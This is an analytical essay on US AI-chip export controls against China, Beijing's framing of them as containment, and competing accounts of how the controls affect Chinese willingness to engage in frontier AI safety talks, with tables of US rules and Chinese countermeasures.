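# Chinese views of US chip controls as containment, and their effect on AI safety engagement

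## The chip controls and the question they raise

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China advanced AI chips and much of the machinery used to make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the rules and has revised them under two presidents, usually to tighten them but occasionally to loosen them. The US government defends these chip controls on national security grounds. The Chinese government calls them containment (遏制), meaning an attempt to hold back China's development as a whole, and a technology blockade (技术封锁), an older phrase for any foreign refusal to supply technology.

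The controls may have strengthened China's drive for self-reliance, the policy of replacing foreign technology with domestic technology, above all in semiconductors. They may also have made China less willing to work with others on frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable AI systems, such as loss of human control or help with a biological or cyber attack. People often treat evidence for one of these effects as evidence for the other.

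### What an AI chip is for

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia sells the best-known ones. An AI model is a file of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions. Training means running text through the model in batches and adjusting the parameters a little after each one to improve the model's predictions. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token of text (a token is roughly three quarters of a word).

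Training a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so one chip would need about 9,500 years. To train the model in three months, a company would need close to 39,000 of them, wired together to work as one machine. Running the finished model for users, known as inference, takes more chips.

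Few companies can design or make such chips, and China has had to import the best ones. The Chinese term for such a dependency is 卡脖子, "gripping the neck", usually translated as "chokepoint". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay hostile to the controls, traces the American use of the idea partly to AI safety researchers, who by 2018 were treating computing power as a key factor in the misuse of AI. According to the essay, the worry narrowed in 2021 and 2022 from misuse by anyone to misuse by China. If that history is right, the chip controls and the case for AI safety have some shared origins, which gives a suspicious official in Beijing a reason to interpret talk of frontier risk as another argument for the controls.

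### How a licence rule and an Entity List entry work

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) summarises the October 2023 version of the rules. Under that version, a chip needs a licence if it exceeds a numerical threshold for either total performance or performance density (performance relative to the chip's size). To sell such a chip to a Chinese customer, an exporter had to apply to BIS, which applied a presumption of denial, meaning it refused unless the applicant gave a good reason to approve the sale. The 2026 rules replace this presumption with "case-by-case review".

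The 2023 rule also covers any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips go, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the controls by buying through a foreign subsidiary. BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), though officials disputed whether a loophole had ever existed. Manufacturing outside the US often does not avoid the controls either, because the "foreign direct product" rules extend US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for shipping foreign-made sensors and car software to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei without a licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates*.

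The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds an organisation to the Entity List by name when it has reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the organisation's activities are contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers then need a licence to send it goods, software or technology under US jurisdiction. Anyone may apply, but BIS generally presumes denial. A listing does not freeze assets or bar American scientists from meeting a listed laboratory's staff, although handing over controlled technology at such a meeting would count as an export. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Washington later suspended that extension, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that the suspension runs to 10 January 2027.

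For years, a Chinese firm could still rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, as the law firm WilmerHale recalls in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule of 16 November 2026 changed this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are bound for a data centre that gives a company with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". One H100 scores a little under 16,000 on that scale, so the threshold is roughly 760 such chips, about a fiftieth of the cluster in the illustration above. Data centres that already rent out this much must obtain a licence to continue. Hindustan Times' *China plays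 long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%.

### The US measures and their stated aims

The US targeted individual companies before 2022, but its rule of 7 October 2022 restricted the whole of China's access to a class of goods. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) called this a "significant sea change" in policy.

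Many of the later changes to the controls seem to have been attempts to close gaps. Chip designers such as Nvidia engineered products to fall just below the 2022 thresholds, and BIS revised the thresholds a year later (Reuters, *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*). Nvidia then made the H20 for the Chinese market within the new limits. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 but reversed that decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Huawei reportedly used shell companies to have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make two million chip components for it, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. In January 2025 BIS gave chip factories new procedures for checking their customers.

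The December 2024 package was broader. It covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on (the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls*, 2024), and added 140 names to the Entity List (*Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, 2024).

Most of the stated aims in the table come from BIS documents. The aim of the 2022 rule comes from a BIS notice summarizing its purpose, and the aim of the December 2024 package comes from the BIS release *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The other BIS sources are the rules *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The November 2026 aim comes from a Commerce Department statement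 quoted in Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

| Date | What Washington did | Aim it stated |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2018 | Barred US firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company; lifted the ban in July after a settlement | Punish false statements to BIS in a case about sanctions on Iran and North Korea |
| 16 May 2019 | Put Huawei on the Entity List | Counter activities against US national security; BIS cited alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran |
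| 7 October 2022 | Required licences for advanced chips, supercomputer items and chipmaking equipment bound for China; restricted related work by Americans | Restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage" (BIS) |
| 17 October 2023 | Added the density test, more equipment and more countries | Restrict further the technology China could use to modernise its military (BIS) |
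| 2 December 2024 | Added memory and equipment; listed 140 organisations | Impair China's capability to make chips for weapons and for AI with military uses (BIS) |
| 15 January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement; announced on 13 May that it would not enforce it | Spread US AI technology among allies and keep it from adversaries; on dropping the rule, relieve US firms of burdens (BIS) |
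| 16 January 2025 | Set new checks for chip factories | Protect national security and help factories comply (BIS) |
| 25 March 2025 | Listed 80 organisations, many of them Chinese | Among other aims, restrict China's high-performance computing for military use (BIS) |
| April 2025 | Halted sales of the H20; reversed this in July | Keep the chips out of Chinese supercomputers, by Nvidia's account to investors |
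| 29 August 2025 | Ended licence-free supply of equipment to foreign-owned chip plants in China | Close a loophole that put US companies at a disadvantage (BIS) |
| 29 September 2025 | Extended the Entity List to majority-owned affiliates; later suspended | Close loopholes (BIS) |
| 13 January 2026 | Allowed case-by-case review of sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips | Strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" while protecting national security (BIS) |
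| 16 November 2026 | Required licences for large-scale remote access by Chinese firms, and for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil | Stop firms from getting round existing limits through data centres in third countries (Reuters) |

The last of these took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the same day. The following week, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over the diversion of chips to China. The opening for the H200 may also be closing. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, refers to a halt in shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H200. It also reports that a White House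 adviser warned of tighter controls if some of the most advanced chips prove to have reached China.

Nearly all the aims in the table are military, or concern the enforcement of rules with military aims. Other American statements go further. Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. When the remote-access rule came out, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed it as a way to "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Keeping a lead over China is a different goal from keeping chips out of Chinese weapons, and much closer to what Beijing means by containment.

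Facts about who uses the chips do not settle what the controls are intended to do. The Cairo Review maintains that the companies behind China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. In March 2025, BIS listed 12 organisations for developing AI, supercomputers and AI chips for users close to China's military industry. Both can be right, since they concern different organisations. The same chip can train a chatbot or simulate a weapon, so controls aimed only at military use would still hold back civilian firms, and their effect on those firms does not show their intent.

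The Biden administration answered the charge of containment by describing its policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies. Chinese officials now use the phrase as a criticism. Some later US decisions are hard to reconcile with a plan to stop China's development altogether. According to licensing data reported by Reuters, the US approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The remote-access rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

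### Two claims about the effect on China

The self-reliance claim holds that the controls made China try harder to replace foreign chips. CSIS says China responded by "doubling down on its existing deeply subsidized development efforts". Because the subsidies came before the controls, the claim is about extra effort, and supporting it requires evidence of spending, output or purchases beyond the path China was already on. CSIS cites a Huawei phone with 33 Chinese components and five foreign ones, which shows progress but not what Huawei would have built with free access to American parts.

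The engagement claim is that the controls made China less willing to work on frontier risk. An essay in the Cairo Review says that US policy "has blocked" progress towards an international regime for AI safety, and that no such regime can work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. The need for Chinese participation is hard to dispute, but showing that US policy blocked progress requires evidence that the controls led to a decision in Beijing. A regime can also stall because Washington loses interest, and the same essay reports early signs of this from the Trump administration in 2025.

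The self-reliance claim can be true even if the engagement claim is false, because Chinese buyers can seek self-reliance without resenting the United States. A Chinese data-centre operator who cannot count on Nvidia's deliveries has reason to buy a worse domestic chip, whatever he thinks of American motives. Warmer relations would not remove that reason, because a prudent buyer would remember that the H20 went from legal to banned to legal again within about three months.

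Talks on frontier risk depend instead on whether China's leaders fear the risk, what they expect the other side to do about it, and what they would lose by talking. A government can distrust a supplier and still want an agreement with it on accidents. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements to limit strategic arms while the Western allies went on restricting the sale of advanced computers to Moscow. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that in November 2026 China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the remote-access rule and asked for consultation in the same statement, and that a dialogue between officials on AI safety was still expected.

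The engagement claim could still be true. Beijing could choose linkage, making progress on AI safety depend on concessions on chips. Or its officials could come to see every American safety proposal as another form of containment. It is also possible that China would have pursued self-reliance just as hard without the controls, but talks less about AI safety because of them.

### What counts as engagement

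Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "engagement" loosely. It can mean that China attends meetings, agrees to a text, or changes its conduct.

Attending a meeting commits China to little. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, China presented its own AI Safety and Development Institute, a network of safety organisations, at a closed meeting that The Cairo Review's essayist joined. Agreeing to a text commits it to more, because others can quote the text back. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of frontier AI, at a summit in England in November 2023, two weeks after BIS tightened the chip controls. An example of a change in conduct would be a Chinese developer withholding a model because tests showed it could help someone make a pathogen.

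Engagement at one level does not guarantee engagement at the next. According to the same essay, Chinese firms were releasing advanced models around the time of the Paris meeting, in some cases without the guardrails against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse that some American companies prioritise. Controls could therefore weaken conduct without changing attendance, or reduce attendance without changing conduct, so a count of meetings would not show their effect on conduct.

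Track I talks are between governments, whose representatives can commit their states and so tend to keep to their instructions. Track II talks are unofficial meetings between experts and former officials, who can try out ideas but cannot make commitments for their states. Track 1.5 talks mix serving officials with outsiders. Frequent Track II talks are therefore weak evidence of what Beijing will accept, though they can show which ideas Chinese experts are free to discuss.

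For Track I, the public record is often a readout, a government's published summary of a meeting. Each side writes its readout for its own audiences and leaves out agreements and complaints it would rather not publicize. Readers can be fairly confident that a point in both the Chinese and American readouts was made at the meeting. If only the Chinese readout mentions chips, that shows Beijing wants the world to know it complained, but not how much of the meeting the complaint took up.

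## How controls could raise or lower China's willingness to talk

The chip controls could make Chinese officials less willing to discuss frontier risk, either because the controls have made them distrust American proposals or because they are holding out for relief. The controls could also make them more willing, by convincing them that China cannot catch up or, less obviously, by pushing China to make enough of its own chips that American ones matter less. Or the controls could make no difference. These five accounts can be hard to tell apart in practice, and several of the people quoted below hold more than one.

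### Mistrust

The controls could make China less willing to discuss AI safety by leading its officials to distrust American arguments about security. American officials justify the controls on security grounds, but Chinese companies with civilian products also lose access to chips, so officials in Beijing may conclude that the real aim is to keep China behind. If Americans then propose that developers test models before release, or stop publishing models that anyone can download, Chinese officials may see this as another attempt to hold China back, because it is also justified by danger and would also slow Chinese companies.

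Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). In *2028* (2026), the American AI company Anthropic asked Washington to tighten the chip controls and also supported safety talks with Chinese experts, which gave readers who shared this suspicion more grounds for it. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the company of urging tougher measures instead of dialogue. Paul Triolo, the consultant who wrote the Cairo Review essay on the controls, argued that how Anthropic describes Chinese AI "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier", the news site Domino Theory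 reported.

If Chinese officials accepted a safety test in a Chinese standard or a UN text but refused the same test from an American delegation, that would be a sign that chip controls had made them distrust the United States. Easing the controls would not change this quickly, since Washington can withdraw an export licence after granting it.

But Chris McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the suspicion may be older than the controls. McGuire is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and led US-China AI policy in Biden's National Security Council. He says leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. On that view, Beijing would have distrusted American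 safety proposals even without the chip controls.

McGuire's colleague Sebastian Mallaby replied to him in the podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that he had just met Chinese academics and heads of AI labs who were debating how to keep models in line with human intentions. Mallaby took this as evidence that Chinese attitudes are less fixed than the history suggests. It is also evidence that three and a half years of chip controls had not ended this debate in China, at least among people who meet foreign journalists.

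### Linkage

Even if Beijing did not see safety talks as a trap, it could withhold them because Washington wants them, and demand relief from the controls in return. The two governments have made this easy by discussing AI and trade in the same meetings. In September 2026, their teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to discuss AI testing standards and an emergency channel with Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also handles trade with Washington.

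McGuire believes that Beijing already treats safety talks as a way to obtain technology. His main example is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where Chinese diplomats complained about the chip controls. But complaining about the controls is weaker than making talks conditional on easing them. Linkage in the strict sense would mean that Chinese officials postponed a session, cited a new chip rule as the reason, and returned once Washington suspended the rule.

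Mark MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that the Chinese authorities do not want American chips in their AI systems, because Washington could exploit the dependence at any time. If so, an offer to relax chip controls would do very little to make Beijing more willing to talk. But Chinese companies seem to want the chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud provider who called the impact of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Beijing could also ask for relief on chipmaking machines, which would support self-reliance, whereas imported chips would undercut it.

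In a softer version of linkage, Beijing keeps talking so that Washington will not add more controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said after the Shenzhen summit that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls", in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen described Xi's goal as to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". China might then respond to a new control with better attendance and warmer words but little substance. The softer version may well be true, but anyone who invokes both versions can explain a walkout and warmer talks equally well, so linkage below means only the strict version.

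### Pressure

McGuire proposes a "maximum pressure" campaign alongside talks only about safety. He argues that China is about eight months behind in AI and believes it can catch up, so it will refuse any limit that might stop it. He says China's factories will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms have, and that China makes up part of the shortfall by buying, renting and smuggling American chips. If Washington cut off that supply, he thinks, the gap could grow to 18 or 24 months. Chinese leaders would then lose hope of catching up and start to fear American models. He expects they would accept limits on their own AI in return for even modest limits on America's, and would comply for fear that Washington, with its better models, would catch them cheating.

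Anthropic likewise writes that the prospects for productive engagement are best when the United States has a large lead. Bessent shares this view. Domino Theory reports that he doubted the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were "this far ahead of us". He seems to have acted on the idea. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that he pushed for months for the rule on remote access to chips and got it hours before leaving for the November talks.

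If they are right, Chinese interest in limits that bind both countries should grow with the American lead and fade as the lead shrinks. This is hard to check because estimates of the lead differ. McGuire puts it at eight months and Mallaby at three to six, while Trump claimed "at least a year", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The effects of other causes could also be mistaken for effects of the controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the turning point for the revival of talks was the announcement in April 2026 of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found unknown flaws in software. The announcement demonstrated American capability, but it supports the claim about chip controls only if the controls are why no Chinese lab built such a model first.

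The law professor Peter Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. This is the most serious objection to McGuire's argument, and McGuire's own evidence supports it. If Chinese strategists believe that the leading power uses arms control to stay ahead, a wider American lead should make them warier of signing. The United States may also lose interest in a deal if it is ahead. McGuire's bargain requires some limits on American models, but Trump told reporters in September that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

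McGuire could reply that fear changes minds when argument fails. Washington and Moscow had achieved nothing of substance before the Cuban Missile Crisis, but they signed their first nuclear agreements nine months after it. Salib would also keep up the pressure, but would use it to get a deal. Salib argues that Washington should be ready to threaten China with throttling, and to give up that threat if both sides agree to pace their AI development. This would avoid leaving China permanently in second place, though Beijing might not believe the offer.

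### Confidence

The fourth account combines points from writers who mostly argue about other things. On this account, the controls lead Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, which helps domestic suppliers improve. As supply grows, each new American rule does less harm. Officials then have less to ask for on chips and less reason to fear that a safety agreement would lock China into a weak position, so they can discuss safety on its merits. MacCarthy supports the first half of this account, since he thinks the controls do nothing except help Beijing's push for self-sufficiency. Triolo, in The Cairo Review, expects the pressure on Chinese firms to ease as domestic sources expand.

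In that case, talks would probably resume even if the US did not ease its controls, and Chinese officials would gradually stop raising chips at them. These changes would probably follow increases in Chinese chip output, with a lag, and depend little on when the US changes its rules.

Anthropic disputes the premise, citing an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures would give China little reason for confidence. But Beijing may care more about security of supply than about matching Nvidia. MacCarthy thinks Chinese officials accept that China will trail Nvidia for a time and prefer that to permanent dependence.

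Confidence that it can catch up could also make China less willing to make an agreement. McGuire argues that this belief is exactly what prevents a serious deal. The effect of confidence may differ by level of engagement. A confident government might be more willing to attend talks and discuss testing methods, yet still refuse any text that limits what it may build.

### No effect

China may also engage, or decline to, for reasons that have little to do with chips. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China discussed several with Andrew Polk in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. She thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that China's own progress is the problem. She also thinks a major security incident might change its approach to openly released models, but even then Beijing might close itself off rather than share what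 happened.

Regulatory habit may also explain some Chinese reluctance to cooperate on AI safety. Technology analyst Poe Zhao writes in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express) that recent Chinese guidance mentions models that deceive evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves. China's binding rules, however, apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI labs while models are in training, and Chinese law has no obvious place for such evaluators. If China refused that proposal, the refusal might look like resentment over chip controls even if it was unrelated to them.

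On this account, Chinese engagement should respond to incidents, new models and leaders' meetings, while a new chip rule should produce only a protest. Chinese officials did raise chips in Geneva, and in July 2026 Xi paired a call to keep AI under human control with a warning against "overstretching the national security concept". Such complaints are evidence that controls affect engagement only when China also cancels, refuses or withdraws something, because diplomats raise standing complaints in most meetings and give up nothing by doing so.

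McGuire partly shares this view. He told Mallaby that the Biden team considered managing AI jointly with China but decided that Beijing would not cooperate in good faith. So he believes that forgoing the controls would have achieved nothing and that tightening them would achieve a good deal. Both can be true if the controls so far have been too leaky to change Beijing's mind, but in that case the record since 2022 is weak evidence for or against his view.

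Since BIS dates its rules precisely, the timing of China's responses offers the cleanest comparison.

| Account | After new controls | After relief | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistrust | Officials grow colder to American proposals, even those unrelated to chips | Little change at first | China adopts American safety proposals soon after a tightening |
| Linkage | Talks stall, and Beijing names chips as the reason | Talks resume | Talks continue through new controls, or stay stalled after relief |
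| Pressure | As the US lead widens, Beijing offers limits on both sides | Interest fades as China catches up | The lead widens and Beijing only races harder |
| Confidence | Talks recover as domestic supply grows, without relief | Little change, or a slower recovery if buyers return to American chips | Supply grows and officials press as hard as ever on chips |
| No effect | Protests, but no change in engagement | No change | Engagement repeatedly shifts after chip decisions when little else has changed |

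### The American dispute over tighter or looser controls

In May 2026, when news broke that the US and Chinese governments were considering AI talks, American experts disagreed about whether the talks needed tighter or looser chip controls.

One argument for tighter controls is that Washington cannot take back chips sold to China, while a promise given in exchange can lapse. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, says that a promise about AI would also be impossible to check: "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (quoted in Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Anthropic adds that a close race is itself dangerous, because companies on both sides would rush out models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. McGuire sees no need to offer concessions for cooperation that serves both countries. Neither wants a terrorist to build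 a biological weapon with an AI model, and Washington and Moscow cooperated quietly on locks for nuclear weapons while opposing each other on almost everything else.

Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 but has since changed his mind. He argues that Washington had to choose whether to focus first on the danger of China having powerful AI or on the danger of powerful AI spreading to terrorists and rogue states, because China would not help with the second if it were treated as the enemy. The controls have not stopped Chinese labs from building strong models. Anyone can download many of these models, and no one can recall a downloaded model or switch it off during an attack. American limits on such models would achieve little if Chinese ones remained available, but the two countries together could impose limits on everyone else, who depend on them for chips and models. Mallaby calls the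 controls "an act of aggression", and he told The Wire China that he would consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact. Triolo has suggested a smaller first step, easing limits on chips for running models as a confidence-building measure. He also fears that without dialogue, a government that believed its rival was close to a decisive breakthrough might attack the rival's data centres.

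Much of the disagreement is about how valuable a lead of a few months is. McGuire thinks it will become more valuable as AI improves, so easing chip controls would be a very large concession. Mallaby thinks that how quickly a country puts AI to use matters more, so easing them would be a small concession. They also disagree about whether Beijing would keep a bargain, and on that question both rely more on Cold War analogies than on China's actions since 2022.

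MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chips out of the safety talks. Experts would exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, and neither side would make its conduct depend on the other's. Washington would neither offer chips in return for Chinese restraint nor use the talks to slow Chinese AI. They warn in particular against pressing China to restrict its open models, which Beijing would see as an indirect form of containment. McGuire also wants chips off the agenda but, unlike them, hopes for negotiated limits eventually. Their plan needs Beijing to agree to keep the issues separate, which it would refuse to do if it were linking safety talks to chip controls.

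In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published two weeks after the Shenzhen summit, the research firm Rhodium Group describes Washington's choice as either bargaining with China over the controls or enforcing them robustly. It considers a middle path more likely than either.

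## What Chinese officials have said and done about the controls

Chinese officials have protested against the chip controls since the first week, and some of their phrases have hardly changed. Xi Jinping used to raise technology restrictions personally with President Biden, but China's published accounts of Xi's 2026 meetings with Trump in Washington and Shenzhen left the subject out. The Foreign and Commerce Ministries continued to complain about it.

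### What officials said from 2022 to 2024

Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to the rule of 7 October 2022 the next day. She accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its dominance in technology, and predicted that it would isolate itself without stopping China's development. When the Commerce Ministry filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) that December, it added that Washington was overstretching the concept of national security (泛化国家安全). Both ministries were still using that phrase in November 2026.

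In his best-known remark on the subject, on 6 March 2023, Xi said that Western countries led by the United States had pursued "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China, which had brought severe challenges to its development. The sentence does not mention chips, though foreign writers often quote it as Beijing's answer to the chip controls. Xi was speaking to business representatives at China's annual political meetings, after one of the economy's weakest years in decades, and he had reason to blame their difficulties on foreign countries.

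Xi was more specific with Biden. At Woodside, California, in November 2023, he told Biden that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions had seriously harmed China's interests. He said that holding back China's technology meant containing its development and depriving its people of their right to develop. He added a threat in an April 2024 phone call, saying China was "not going to sit back and watch" if Washington insisted on containing its high-tech industries. In Lima that November, he told Biden that "small yard, high fence" was not how a great power should behave.

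The White House readouts of the first two conversations confirm that the two men discussed the matter and give Biden's reply, that the United States would keep its advanced technology from being used against its own security. Despite the complaints, the two leaders agreed at Woodside to hold government talks on AI, and in Lima they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

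### What the phrases claim

The charge of containment concerns Washington's aim. If the charge is true, a narrower chip rule is a more careful version of the same policy, and no change to the performance thresholds would resolve the complaint. Xi's talk of a right to development fits this charge because he presents the Chinese people, rather than a few companies, as the injured party.

A technology blockade, by contrast, can exist whatever the motive behind it. An official who accepted that the controls had a purely military purpose could still say that they cut China off from the best chips. China could also overcome a blockade by making those chips itself.

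Chinese officials who quote the US phrase "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies, say that the set keeps growing, which the record since 2022 supports. In Lima, Xi went further and objected to the controls themselves, however few technologies they cover.

Chinese officials concede more with the charge of overstretching national security than with the other three. It implies that some security controls are legitimate but that Washington's go too far. Beijing could hardly deny that some are legitimate, because it also cites national security to justify its own export controls. This charge also leaves the most room for a bargain, since the two governments can negotiate over which controls are justified.

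On 17 November 2026, the day after the remote-access rule came out, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the state news agency Xinhua reported in *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Neither phrase was new, and the Commerce Ministry had already called the chip package of December 2024 economic coercion. "Long-arm jurisdiction" refers to the rule's reach, since it governs what companies in Singapore or Malaysia may do with chips they have bought. Guo also said the rule ran counter to understandings between the two sides, and the Commerce Ministry said the same that day, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

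That last charge is that the controls breach the truce Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, which paused new tariffs and export controls. Paul Triolo said in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) that Chinese officials regard any new control as a violation of the truce. In making this complaint, Beijing is asking mainly for a freeze on new controls. Under Biden, it regularly called for the controls to be removed, according to the same article.

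### Positions and beliefs

An official statement shows the position a government has chosen to take in public. That position matters because other officials will repeat it and foreign governments will hold Beijing to it. But a statement is much weaker evidence of what China's leaders believe. A leader who privately accepted that the controls were about weapons would still gain by calling them containment, because doing so rallies Chinese business and embarrasses Washington in front of other countries. During a truce, a leader might say nothing about containment despite being convinced of it.

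The wording also depends on its intended readers. In February 2023, after reports that Japan and the Netherlands would join the controls, China's main trade association for chip companies published a protest in Chinese and then a "suggested translation" into English. The Chinese text was far more indignant and read like a call for the domestic industry to pull itself together, according to *China's Chip Industry Dismayed by Multilateral Export Controls* (2023), a summary by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The English version had two important omissions and a mistranslation that made it calmer. The association is not a ministry, but ministries also write for two audiences, and a reader who relies on English versions may underestimate the anger.

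When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 in 2026, Beijing at first resisted them and later let a small number of Chinese technology companies buy the chip in capped quantities, The Korea Times reported. Nvidia took a $400 million charge for unsold stock. Beijing was therefore limiting purchases of American chips while protesting against American limits on them. The protests may still be sincere objections to Washington having the power to decide, but they are a poor guide to how many American chips Beijing wants, and its purchases are a more reliable one.

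### Countermeasures and the reasons Beijing gave

China has taken many measures against American companies and supply chains since 2022. Beijing has given various reasons for them, though outsiders often count them all as retaliation for the chip controls.

| Date | What Beijing did | What came shortly before | Reason Beijing gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2022 | Filed a WTO complaint | The October 2022 chip rule | The chip controls |
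| 21 May 2023 | Told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips | Japanese and Dutch moves to join the controls | Security risks in Micron's products |
| 3 July 2023 | Required export licences for gallium and germanium | New Dutch limits on chipmaking machines | National security |
| 20 October 2023 | Required licences for more kinds of graphite | The chip rule of 17 October | National security |
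| 3 December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | The chip package of 2 December | National security and non-proliferation |
| 4 April 2025 | Required licences for seven rare earth elements | Trump's worldwide tariffs | National security and non-proliferation |
| 13 September 2025 | Opened an inquiry into discrimination against China's chip industry | New Entity List additions | US measures on chips |
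| 9 October 2025 | Extended the rare earth controls, including to some goods made abroad | The US rule on affiliates of listed companies | National security; the ministry cited the affiliates rule days later |
| 22 June 2026 | Barred dual-use exports to 10 US organisations | Additions to a US list of companies linked to China's military | That list |
| 5 August 2026 | Tightened controls on drone parts, among other steps | Measures by the US telecoms regulator and Homeland Security | Those measures |
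| 30 November 2026 | Required licences for some legged robots | The remote-access rule and new tariffs | National security |

Beijing openly presented only the WTO complaint and the inquiry of September 2025 as responses to the chip controls. Both were legal proceedings that withheld nothing American companies needed. The WTO complaint was unlikely to change American policy. Washington maintains that the WTO has no authority to judge national security measures, and the WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, so the losing side can block a ruling by appealing it.

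Beijing usually cited security to justify the measures that did cause damage. One likely reason is that trade rules let a country restrict exports to protect its essential security, but not to punish another country on its own authority. Citing security also allows Beijing to lift a measure later without appearing to have backed down.

The evidence for a link to chips is therefore mostly timing and statements by people close to the government. In July 2023 Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, told China Daily that the gallium and germanium licences were "just a start" and that countermeasures would escalate if the technology restrictions continued. He was retired and could not speak for the ministry, but China Daily, a state newspaper, chose to publish his comments.

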